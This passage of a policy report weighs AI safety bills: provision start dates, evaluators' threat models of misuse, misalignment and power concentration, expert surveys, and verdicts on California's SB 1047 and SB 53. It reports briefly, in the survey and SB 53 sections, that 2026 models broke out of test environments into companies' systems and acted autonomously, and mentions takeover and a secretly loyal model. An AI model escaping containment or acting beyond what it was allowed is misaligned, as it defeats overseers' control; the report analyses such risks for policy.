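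Few people expect most of the danger within 18 months. Someone who spreads the harm evenly over ten years puts 15% of it in that period, and reports 49% if the cut provisions would have started late. Someone who spreads it over twenty years reports 47%, so the difference in timelines has little effect on their views of the bill. With a four-year delay, they would report 58% and 51%.

### Start dates in real laws and drafts

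| Law or draft | What starts | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency halt orders | Almost at once after passage |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Most other measures | 18 months after passage |
| New York RAISE Act | The amended act | January 1, 2027, about a year after signing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits and safety frameworks | January 2028, about 18 months after signing |
| California SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | Annual audits, later dropped | 2030, more than four years after the draft |

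Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the federal bills, but they call the 18 months before most of it takes effect "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed it in early 2027, those provisions would start in the second half of 2028.

Suppose the illustrative bill had a similar schedule, with the shutdown clause starting at once and the other five provisions 18 months later. For an evaluator who fears only misalignment and expects half the harm within those 18 months, the shutdown clause would make up 46% of the original bill's value instead of 30%. Legislators cut that clause, so retention would fall from 45% to 35%. For an evaluator who fears only misuse and expects the same timeline, retention would fall only from 30% to 29%, because the shutdown clause does little against misuse.

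Drafters have reasons to delay when provisions start. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis accompanying the July draft, *SB 53* (2025), noted complaints that AI auditing had too few qualified firms, no agreed standards and poor access to the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly points out that the audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework all rely on methods that don't exist yet.

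A late start can therefore be justified if it makes the provision better. Suppose an audit duty would score 2 against misalignment with today's crude methods and 4 with the methods available in 18 months. If half the harm comes before then, starting now with the crude methods and waiting for the better ones are both worth 2. A duty that started now and switched to the better methods when they arrived would be worth 3. Waiting makes sense for this evaluator only if an early start would cause another problem, such as companies hiring bad auditors and keeping them.

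The committee argued that a legal duty would help create the auditing market. If so, part of the benefit would come before 2030, as firms hired and trained people for the work. But in the same analysis, the committee cited a 2024 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) could be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from that remark is March 2030. On that forecast, the first auditors might have examined systems already as capable as themselves.

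A provision can also start on time but have little effect at first. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would have the power to order an emergency halt of a model almost immediately. If the government's evaluators are among the measures that start later, the secretary would go 18 months without a regular source of evidence about when to use that power.

Officials can shorten some of these delays. Governor Newsom planned a December 2026 order that would let California agencies start preparing for new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has gone further and told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The first audits will be fairly basic unless the auditing industry has grown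 much faster than California's legislators expected in 2025.

### Quick measures and slow institutions

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years often favor measures that work immediately, such as emergency powers or safety commitments from the few companies already at the frontier. A new regulator needs time to hire staff, and safety features built into chips take years to design and install. People who expect the danger in the late 2030s or later have more reason to want auditors, technical standards, trained officials and international agreements, which become more useful as they mature.

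One argument for putting the quick measures first is that legislators can build the slow institutions later if the danger turns out to be distant, but they get no second chance if it is close. The weakness of this argument is that the slow institutions will still take years to build if they are started later. If California waited until 2029 to pass an audit duty, and the industry still needed the four years that the committee allowed in 2025, the audits would begin in 2033.

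A provision that starts immediately may still work slowly. An incident report prevents harm only if officials read it, understand it and act on it, which takes time. Someone who expects AI to improve very suddenly might therefore lower the score for incident reporting, in addition to adjusting for its start date. A halt order needs fewer steps, at least if someone notices the danger.

### Whether short timelines deserve priority

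An evaluator who thinks a timeline is likely may still think little can be done about it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates these two questions by defining "leverage" as the good a strategy would do if a given timeline turned out to be right, however probable that timeline is. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, but does not present them as forecasts.

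The usual case for concentrating on short timelines is that few people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover, the extreme form of misalignment, is higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. A small group is more likely to seize power in the 2027 scenario, while China or another authoritarian state is more likely to lead in the 2045 scenario. One author estimated that a future without AI takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the other estimated 54%. An effort aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to do the same good.

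Forethought concludes in a short note that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. People who can start immediately should focus on the shorter timelines in that range, and funders on the longer ones, because money takes time to spend well. Work on making the future better if no takeover happens, which includes preventing AI-enabled coups, probably has the most leverage if full automation is more than ten years away. Forethought calls the note rough and says that a different scenario could have come out best if the estimates had been made on another day.

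The note is about how to use people and money, but its argument also affects the delay adjustment. Expected harm depends on severity as well as probability, and a takeover destroys more value if the future would otherwise have gone well. Suppose an evaluator thinks takeover is equally likely in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, and the cut provisions would have started between the two. If the evaluator counts only probability, half the harm comes too early for those provisions to prevent, and retention is 62%. With Forethought's estimates of the value at stake, the early share falls to 44% or 39%, and retention to 59% or 57%. Even if Forethought is right, its argument would hardly change this evaluator's verdict. It matters more to a group deciding which bill to work on for the next two years.

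### What can happen after a weak law passes

A retention share is calculated as if the final text were permanent, but legislatures amend laws. Suppose there is an even chance that legislators will restore all three cut provisions of the illustrative bill after three years. Someone who fears only misalignment and expects 80% of the harm after that date should add 4.4 points to the final law (0.5 × 0.8 × 11), which raises retention from 45% to 67%. Someone who expects only 20% of the harm after that date should add only 1.1 points, which raises retention to 51%. The chance of a later amendment therefore makes a weak law look better mainly to people with long timelines.

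California began considering stronger rules in less than three years. In September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a shutdown requirement, outside evaluators and broader incident reporting (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The agencies' November report also proposes state safety standards and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. None of the November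 proposals is law yet.

It is hard to tell how much credit SB 53 deserves for this. The plan to have outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks builds directly on SB 53, which requires those frameworks. The shutdown requirement comes from the vetoed SB 1047, so that idea returned without ever having been law. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after the summer's test incidents. An evaluator should credit the weak law only with the extra chance of amendment it creates, which may be small. Amendments that depend on public alarm are also less likely for a threat that stays hidden, such as a model secretly loyal to a chief executive.

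A weak law can also block a stronger one. The June 2026 first draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states. A Senate draft in September combined a federal power to block unsafe models with another override of state law, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

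Someone who expects the danger by 2029 would see a three-year override as covering nearly all the time that matters. Someone who expects it in the 2040s could treat the same clause as a pause, but would lose more from a permanent override, which would also block decades of improvements by the states.

By December, all three main federal bills left stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

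### When fears and timelines go together

Beliefs about threats are linked to beliefs about timelines. Forethought expects earlier automation of AI research to bring faster progress afterwards, which leaves less time to catch a misaligned system or stop a coup. One Forethought author put the risk of a coup in the United States, if that country dominates AI, at roughly 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in the 2035 scenario and 7% in the 2045 scenario. Across the same scenarios, the author's estimate for other catastrophes, mainly war and biological weapons, rises from 3% to 4% to 5%, partly because more people would have dangerous abilities for longer. Someone who accepted these guesses and then moved to shorter timelines would also assign misuse a smaller share of the total threat.

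The pattern has exceptions. The author's estimate for extreme power concentration anywhere in the world is similar in the three scenarios (24%, 20% and 25%), because a greater chance of Chinese dominance offsets the lower risk of an American coup. People who fear misuse can also have short timelines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

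The next table shows the illustrative bill's retention shares for evaluators who fear a single threat and expect either 10% or 50% of its harm in the first 18 months.

| Only fear | Harm in first 18 months | Retention if cut provisions start late | Retention if kept provisions start late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| Misuse | 50% | 46% | 18% |
| Misalignment | 10% | 48% | 42% |
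| Misalignment | 50% | 62% | 29% |

Suppose everyone who fears misuse has the longer timeline and everyone who fears misalignment has the shorter one. If the cut provisions would have started late, the two groups report 32% and 62%. A researcher would find the same 30-point gap whether they sorted people by what they fear or by timeline, so adding the two results would give 60 points, twice the real disagreement.

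If the kept provisions start late, the same groups report 28% and 29%. Fears and timelines each change the verdict by at least 10 points when the other stays fixed, but these similar figures would make both seem irrelevant.

To separate the two influences, a researcher needs people who don't fit the pattern, such as someone who fears misuse and expects it soon. When the cut provisions start late, that person reports 46%. Timelines then account for 14 of the 30 points, and threat models for the other 16.

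## What expert surveys show

The scores in the illustrative bill are invented, so they can't show whether real opinions about provisions change much from one threat to another. Two surveys give some evidence on this. In one, experts judged how well various measures would work against different risks, and these judgments resemble the scores r(i,t). In the other, experts estimated the chance of different AI catastrophes, and these estimates are closer to the threat shares q(t).

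### Twenty-seven measures and four risks

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Seventy-six replied. For each of 27 measures a developer could take, they rated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks from the EU AI Act. The table shows the share who strongly or somewhat agreed for eight of the measures.

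| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | CBRN | Harm to democratic processes | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 91% | 91% | 72% | 70% |
| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| Third-party audits before release | 79% | 87% | 62% | 79% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68% | 84% | 51% | 66% |
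| Capability restrictions | 72% | 75% | 49% | 33% |
| Customer checks | 62% | 70% | 53% | 39% |
| Registration of large training runs | 42% | 46% | 32% | 34% |

The risk assessment covers potential misuse and dangerous capabilities, so it is the closest match to testing before release. Registering training runs is a form of compute reporting. The customer checks are an access control, since a developer uses them to screen who can use its models.

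Uuk and colleagues single out the first three measures. More than 60% of the experts thought each would work against every one of the four risks, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of ten. This is evidence against the idea that a provision's value depends heavily on the threat, since the risks include ones as different as biological weapons and biased decisions.

The experts' written comments suggest why the same measures were rated highly so widely. Many compared incident reporting to the systems airlines use, and several wanted it to cover near misses. They valued outside auditors for being unbiased, and warned that a company's own risk assessment may favor release. These are reasons to let outsiders see what a company is doing, which is useful against almost any danger.

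However, the three measures don't rank highest for every risk. Audits tie for seventh on democratic processes, behind whistleblower protections. On bias, incident reporting ties for sixth, and the top measure is giving approved outside researchers deeper access to models. The coalition letter of September 2026 put independent evaluation ahead of whistleblower protections, which matches the experts' ranking for three of the four risks but not for democratic processes.

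Registering large training runs ranked last or close to last for every risk. About a fifth of the experts were neutral about it, so the low figures partly reflect doubt about what registration would achieve. In the illustrative bill, compute reporting is the second most valuable provision against misuse. The survey gives very little support for that ranking if the government only learns from the reports who is training a large model. The survey didn't cover identity checks by cloud providers, which compute reporting can also include.

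### Agreement as a provision weight

The agreement rates can serve as scores in a rough calculation. If a bill contains only incident reporting and third-party audits, and legislators delete the audits, the retention share for CBRN risks is 91 / (91 + 87), or 51%. It is 53% for critical sectors, 54% for democratic processes and 47% for bias, a range of only seven percentage points.

A longer bill can give an even narrower range. Testing, compute reporting, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in the illustrative bill each have a rough counterpart in the survey. Legislators cut the first two and kept the others. If registering training runs stands in for compute reporting, the survey's agreement rates give a retention share of 55% to 58%, whichever of the four risks an evaluator fears. The invented scores for the same four provisions give 24% for misuse, 62% for misalignment and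 64% for power concentration.

The pattern holds across all 27 measures. Measures that won wide agreement for one risk usually did so for the others, with correlations from 0.61 (critical sectors and bias) to 0.91 (critical sectors and CBRN). By Hand's proof, described earlier, any weighting of the four risks would give the measures values that correlate at least 0.77 with those from equal weighting. For the illustrative bill, the minimum was 0.16. On this evidence, real provisions seem more like Dawes's student measurements, where the weights made little difference, than like the illustrative bill.

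Experts also often disagreed about whether a measure would reduce a given risk. If each answer is scored 1 when the expert agreed that the measure would reduce the risk and 0 otherwise, the choice of risk accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers about incident reporting. It accounts for only about 12% for capability restrictions, the measure that depends most on the risk. The rest is variation among experts considering the same risk. Some of it is noise, because the zeros include experts who were neutral or didn't know, but it suggests that two people who fear the same attack will often disagree about whether a given provision would help prevent it.

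A factor that explains only a small share of the variation among individuals can still produce a large difference between groups. Among the experts, 75% supported capability restrictions for CBRN risks and 33% supported them for bias. Support for customer checks was 70% for CBRN risks and 39% for bias. Both measures keep a dangerous ability away from people who would abuse it. That helps against someone planning an epidemic, but a biased model can do harm even when used by a customer with no bad intentions.

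Retention therefore varies more across risks when legislators cut controls on access. If a bill lost capability restrictions and customer checks but kept incident reporting and whistleblower protections, retention calculated from the agreement rates would be 53% for CBRN risks and 66% for bias. None of the three threat models covers bias, and excluding it lowers the highest figure to 58%, for democratic processes.

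### Why the survey may understate the differences

An expert can agree that a measure "would effectively reduce" a risk whether it removes a little of the danger or most of it. Suppose all experts agree that two provisions work, but one removes 2% of the harm and the other removes 40%. If legislators delete the stronger provision, an estimate based on agreement rates would show the law keeping 50% of its benefit, when it actually keeps about 5% (2 / 42). Relying on agreement rates therefore moves estimates of a law's remaining benefit toward a simple count of its provisions.

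In the example with incident reporting and audits, counting only the experts who strongly agreed widens the gap in retention from seven points to 21, with a low of 42% for bias and a high of 63% for critical sectors. Strong agreement doesn't measure effect either, since an expert can be certain that a provision will help only a little. But the tripling of the gap shows that the near-uniform verdicts result in large part from how the survey recorded opinions.

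Whistleblower protections also rank differently when only strong agreement is counted. For harm to democratic processes, 39% of the experts strongly agreed that these protections would work, a larger share than for any other measure, including incident reporting (36%). This modestly supports the earlier argument that whistleblowers matter most when the people in charge are the problem.

The survey largely omits two of this report's three threat models. Of the four risks it covers, critical sectors and CBRN account for much of misuse. None of the four is misalignment, although a misaligned system could disrupt a critical sector. The closest to power concentration is harm to democratic processes, but the survey's examples were civil discourse and elections. An expert thinking of fake campaign videos could reasonably expect incident reports to help, but might expect little from them if a company's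 leaders were planning to seize power.

The list of measures also lacks a duty to keep a way to shut a model down. The invented scores for misalignment and power concentration differ most on this provision. The closest measure on the list is a set of limits, chosen by a third party, that would force an immediate halt to development or release. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought such limits would work, depending on the risk, with the highest share for CBRN risks.

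The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions make the measures easier to compare, but they remove some disagreements that matter in a dispute over a real bill. Someone who fears power concentration may doubt that the regulator will be competent or honest, but a government power to approve models can hardly get a negative score when respondents must assume a good regulator. Similarly, the 91% for incident reporting applies to a well-run duty that covers near misses, so it is weak evidence about California's narrower duty.

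The sample is small and probably more worried about AI than a random group of specialists. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. All 76 experts rated every risk, including CBRN, though only 12 specialized in it. They answered in 2024, two years before models broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems.

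### The chance of each catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports a study of 272 experts in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause in the following five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

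| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The uncertainty around these averages is larger than the differences between them. The 95% interval is 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12% to 25% for power centralization. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through either misuse or misalignment, so counting it as a separate threat would count some harm twice.

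The other three chances convert to threat shares of 38% for misuse, 30% for misalignment and 32% for power concentration. An evaluator with those shares would report that 43% of the illustrative bill survived, compared with 44% for an evaluator with equal shares. If every evaluator held the panel's average view and accepted the scores, threat models would produce no disagreement about how much of the bill survived.

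The study's categories match the three threat models only loosely. The power centralization category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize power. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes governments' autonomous weapons programs as well as lone attackers.

The second column of estimates is a rough check on whether safeguards help against some threats more than others. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, 47% for misalignment and 39% for power centralization. These similar reductions again suggest that the threat makes only a moderate difference. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work, and they deliberately left "pragmatic" safeguards vague, so each expert could imagine a different package. An expert on misalignment might have been thinking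 of monitoring inside companies, while an expert on power centralization was thinking of competition law.

The second possibility would fit the study's conclusions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, suggests competition policy and labor protections for problems that guardrails on models can't solve, and frontier AI bills generally contain neither. Even if society as a whole can reduce power concentration about as well as misuse, a bill of this kind may do less about it. The illustrative bill's lower total of 12 is based on that assumption.

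The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively low ones to companies that supply computing power and data. This is consistent with the low support for registering training runs in the 2024 survey, but it is weak evidence about compute reporting, because a cloud company might be able to supply useful information about a danger even if it isn't responsible for it.

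### What similar averages can hide

An average can't show how many people hold the average view. In a panel of 30 experts, ten might fear only misuse, ten only misalignment and ten only power concentration. Their average threat shares would be equal, which gives the illustrative bill 44%, yet ten experts would report 30%, ten 45% and ten 67%. If all 30 instead worried equally about the three threats, the average would be the same but there would be no disagreement.

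The study's panel appears to have been somewhere between these extremes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization were among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no past cases from which to estimate them. In comments on misalignment, some experts expected severe harm and thought existing safeguards would reduce it only slightly. Others argued that AI has no goals of its own and that the risk was implausible with current systems.

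Each expert also chose, from a list of 24, up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27% of the experts, followed by power centralization with 23%. If the experts had shared the same fears, most of them would have picked the same few risks. Some of the spread comes from overlap between the options, since someone afraid of misuse could choose weapons, fraud or disinformation, but the experts still seem to disagree about which risks are most worrying.

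The study's method may also have made the averages more alike, because experts rated the likelihood and severity of harm only for risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 125 in misalignment and 80 in power centralization. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own subject. If all specialists exaggerate the risk they study, the averages can be nearly equal even if most experts would rank the risks very differently when asked about all of them.

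Such exaggeration would affect retention only if it were stronger for some threats than for others, because the overall level of worry cancels out. That level looks high compared with forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments used a much stricter threshold, and one counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

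Equal probabilities don't imply equal threat shares either, because expected harm also depends on severity. The study's scale puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same top category as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million. An evaluator who accepts the panel's average probabilities but regards a catastrophe from power concentration as ten times as bad as one from the other threats would report that 59% of the illustrative bill survived. One who instead gives that extra weight to a misuse catastrophe would report 33%. Both use the same probabilities, so the 26-point gap comes entirely from a value judgement about severity, which the survey's scale had already fixed for its experts.

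The study gives little evidence about timelines. Experts estimated the chance of catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030, but were not asked when in that period the harm would come or how much would follow later. An expert who gave misalignment a 20% chance of causing catastrophe in that period might expect most of the danger in 2027 or in the 2040s.

### Asking the same people about threats and provisions

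Uuk and colleagues asked experts which measures work against each risk, and Saeri and colleagues asked how large each risk is. Neither survey covered both questions, so neither can show whether the experts who fear misuse are the ones who value a testing clause.

Earlier surveys don't fill the gap. GovAI's *New Survey* describes a 2023 study in which 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society considered 50 practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On average, they agreed with all 50. About 98% supported each of five practices: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, limits on how customers use models, and organized attempts to make models misbehave. These results show broad support for the practices but don't help to weigh one provision against another. If a law consisted of those five and legislators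 deleted one, the agreement rates would give a retention share of 80%, whichever one they deleted and whichever threat model the reader assumed.

The question put to experts also mattered, because an expert can think that a company should do something without thinking that a law should require it or that dropping it from a bill would be a serious loss. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) was closer to the drafting of laws. It concerned whether rules should depend on the computing power used in training, a model's capabilities, or its estimated risk. That choice determines which models a provision covers, so it could change the value of every clause in a bill.

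In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed people who knew about the long-term governance of AI, and 107 of the 229 people invited responded. The questions were about "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular policy. Such a goal could connect a person's fear to the provisions they value. For example, someone who fears misalignment might want governments to know what happens inside companies, and therefore value incident reporting. Rethink Priorities shares the results separately from its public announcement and asks readers to follow a policy on resharing them.

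A direct test would copy the gun policy survey by Smart, Morral and Schell, which asked the same people about policies and about each policy's effects. For AI laws, each person would divide 100 points of expected harm among the threats, estimate every provision's effect on each threat, and then say how much of a real bill survived amendment. Researchers could then see whether the threat shares or the effect estimates better explained people's judgments of the bill. They could already do part of this with the data Saeri and colleagues have published, by calculating threat shares for each expert who rated weapons, misalignment and power centralization and measuring how much those shares differ.

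Saeri and colleagues also suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Researchers have used it in debates about AI risk in general. To apply it to a bill, two evaluators could start by exchanging their assumptions one at a time. Suppose the first has threat shares of 60/30/10, accepts the illustrative bill's scores, and reports 37%. The second has shares of 10/30/60, gives testing a score of 3 against misuse instead of 9, and reports 55%. If the first evaluator adopts only the second's score for testing, the verdict rises from 37% to 46%. If the first evaluator adopts only the second's threat shares, it rises to 53%. These two would learn that they disagree mainly about the threats, but another pair with the same two verdicts could learn that they disagree mainly about the scores.

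## Public verdicts on weakened and competing bills

Unlike the two surveys, which asked experts about measures and risks in the abstract, published verdicts concern actual bills. They can serve as observations if each is recorded with four facts: the text the author judged, the threat the author named, the provision the author called decisive, and the author's conclusion. If the author named no threat, that entry has to stay blank. If we assumed that anyone who defends a testing clause must fear misuse, we would be presupposing the link between threats and provisions that we are using the verdicts to test.

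### How legislators weakened SB 1047

California's SB 1047 changed several times in 2024, so a verdict on it is hard to interpret without a date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed the mid-June text, which had five of the illustrative bill's six provisions and a version of the sixth, under which developers would send a safety protocol to the state instead of publishing it. The text also banned the public or commercial release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications and accredit their auditors.

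Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already narrowed it once by then. An earlier version covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and any model as capable as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. The narrower version covered only models that passed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result "severely weakened". Computing power gets cheaper, so $100 million buys a more capable model every year, and the law would have exempted increasingly capable models. He still hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

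The larger cuts came on August 15. Nathan Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|
| A Frontier Model Division oversees developers | No Division; an existing state agency takes over its main tasks |
| Fines possible even if a violation causes no harm | Fines only for harm or an imminent risk |
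| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers must take "reasonable care" |
| Developers specify their tests before training | Developers specify them before release |
| Contractors need their own whistleblowing process | Contractors can use the developer's process |
| Uniform public prices for access to models and computing | No pricing rule |

Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and the state could fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found. The August text therefore had all six provisions in full. It had lost its dedicated regulator and most of the fines that the state could impose before harm occurred, but someone counting provisions would conclude that the bill had improved.

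Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But Anthropic pointed out in its August 21, 2024 letter to Governor Newsom that the attorney general could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. California courts grant such injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, according to Calvin, so the state could rarely use this power.

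The published verdicts on SB 1047 show little sign that this amendment divided people by threat model, although in theory it should have. The prospect of paying damages can deter a company from helping criminals attack a hospital, because the company and the courts will still exist afterwards. It is a weaker deterrent against a permanent loss of human control or a seizure of power, because there may be no court left to sue in.

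### Verdicts on SB 1047

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) named both large-scale misuse and destructive autonomous action by AI systems as possible risks. It still declined to support the bill, and asked legislators to replace most enforcement before harm occurs with liability afterwards. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for anyone to know the right precautions, so regulators might impose the wrong ones. Under its proposal, each developer would write its own safety protocol and would share liability if a flaw in that protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic also wanted to drop the customer checks, narrow the whistleblower protections, and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

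Anthropic considered the August text about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. It praised the duty to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, but still objected to the customer checks and the reporting deadline. The August letter focuses on catastrophic misuse, possibly within one to three years, and doesn't repeat the July letter's reference to autonomous AI. This may be only a difference of emphasis, but a researcher would record a different threat model depending on which letter they read.

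Anthropic's preference for the weaker text doesn't imply that it thought the cuts made the bill better at preventing harm, because it also counted costs. Suppose an evaluator puts the July text's benefits at 10 and its costs at 12, and the August text's benefits at 6 and its costs at 3. The retention share is 60%, but the evaluator would oppose the July text and support the August text.

The policy writer Dean Ball judged the same August text "fundamentally flawed" in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He thought the Frontier Model Division had survived in all but name, since a state board could still issue guidance that would work like rules. He also feared that developers of open models would be liable for what other people did with modified copies. He had found Anthropic's letter sensible but thought its central idea had been lost. As he understood the letter, a company's safety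 plan would largely determine whether the company was liable, but the final text made the plan one consideration among many.

Ball's basic objection was that nobody had yet shown the danger to be real, and he named no threat that he expected to materialize. If AI did become that dangerous, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters mainly about how much danger there was, and less about its source. The level of worry cancels out of a retention share, but it strongly affects whether a bill is worth its costs.

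Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says that the August compromises weakened the bill's protections somewhat, but calls it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought its main addition to existing law was transparency, because outsiders could inspect a company's plans and test results and put pressure on it. Anyone who values the bill for its transparency would lose little from the August cuts, which came with a new duty to publish.

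The sponsors also backed the August text, though they cited different dangers. Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) called the bill's passage through the Assembly "a watershed moment". The group did not want a few technology executives and their investors to decide what was safe for everyone, a concern about private power but not about a seizure of power. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, includes a warning from another sponsor, Encode Justice, about biological weapons and attacks on the financial system and the power grid.

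| Author | Text judged | Threat named | Decisive point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Early June 2024 | None | $100 million threshold | Severely weakened |
| Anthropic | July 2024 | Misuse and autonomous AI | Enforcement before harm | No support without changes |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Misuse | Honest safety protocols and liability | Benefits probably exceed costs |
| Mowshowitz | August 2024 | Catastrophic harm in general | Transparency | Somewhat weaker, but the best available |
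| Ball | August 2024 | None | Vague liability, open models | Fundamentally flawed |
| Economic Security California Action | August 2024 | A few executives deciding what is safe | Safety rules and public computing | A watershed |

### What SB 53 kept, lost and added

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

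SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety framework, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the customer checks and the audits, and it creates no new liability for harm. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum for a covered model was at least $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million.

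In one respect, SB 53 allows earlier enforcement than SB 1047. After the August amendments, SB 1047 allowed fines only for harm or an imminent risk. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, even if nobody is in danger.

Incident reporting is much narrower in SB 53 than it was in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have covered stolen weights, failures of critical controls and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, as long as the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Some of the 2026 test incidents might have qualified, but on a plain reading SB 53 left most of them out. For someone who mainly fears misalignment, this narrowing may be a bigger loss than any provision that was dropped entirely.

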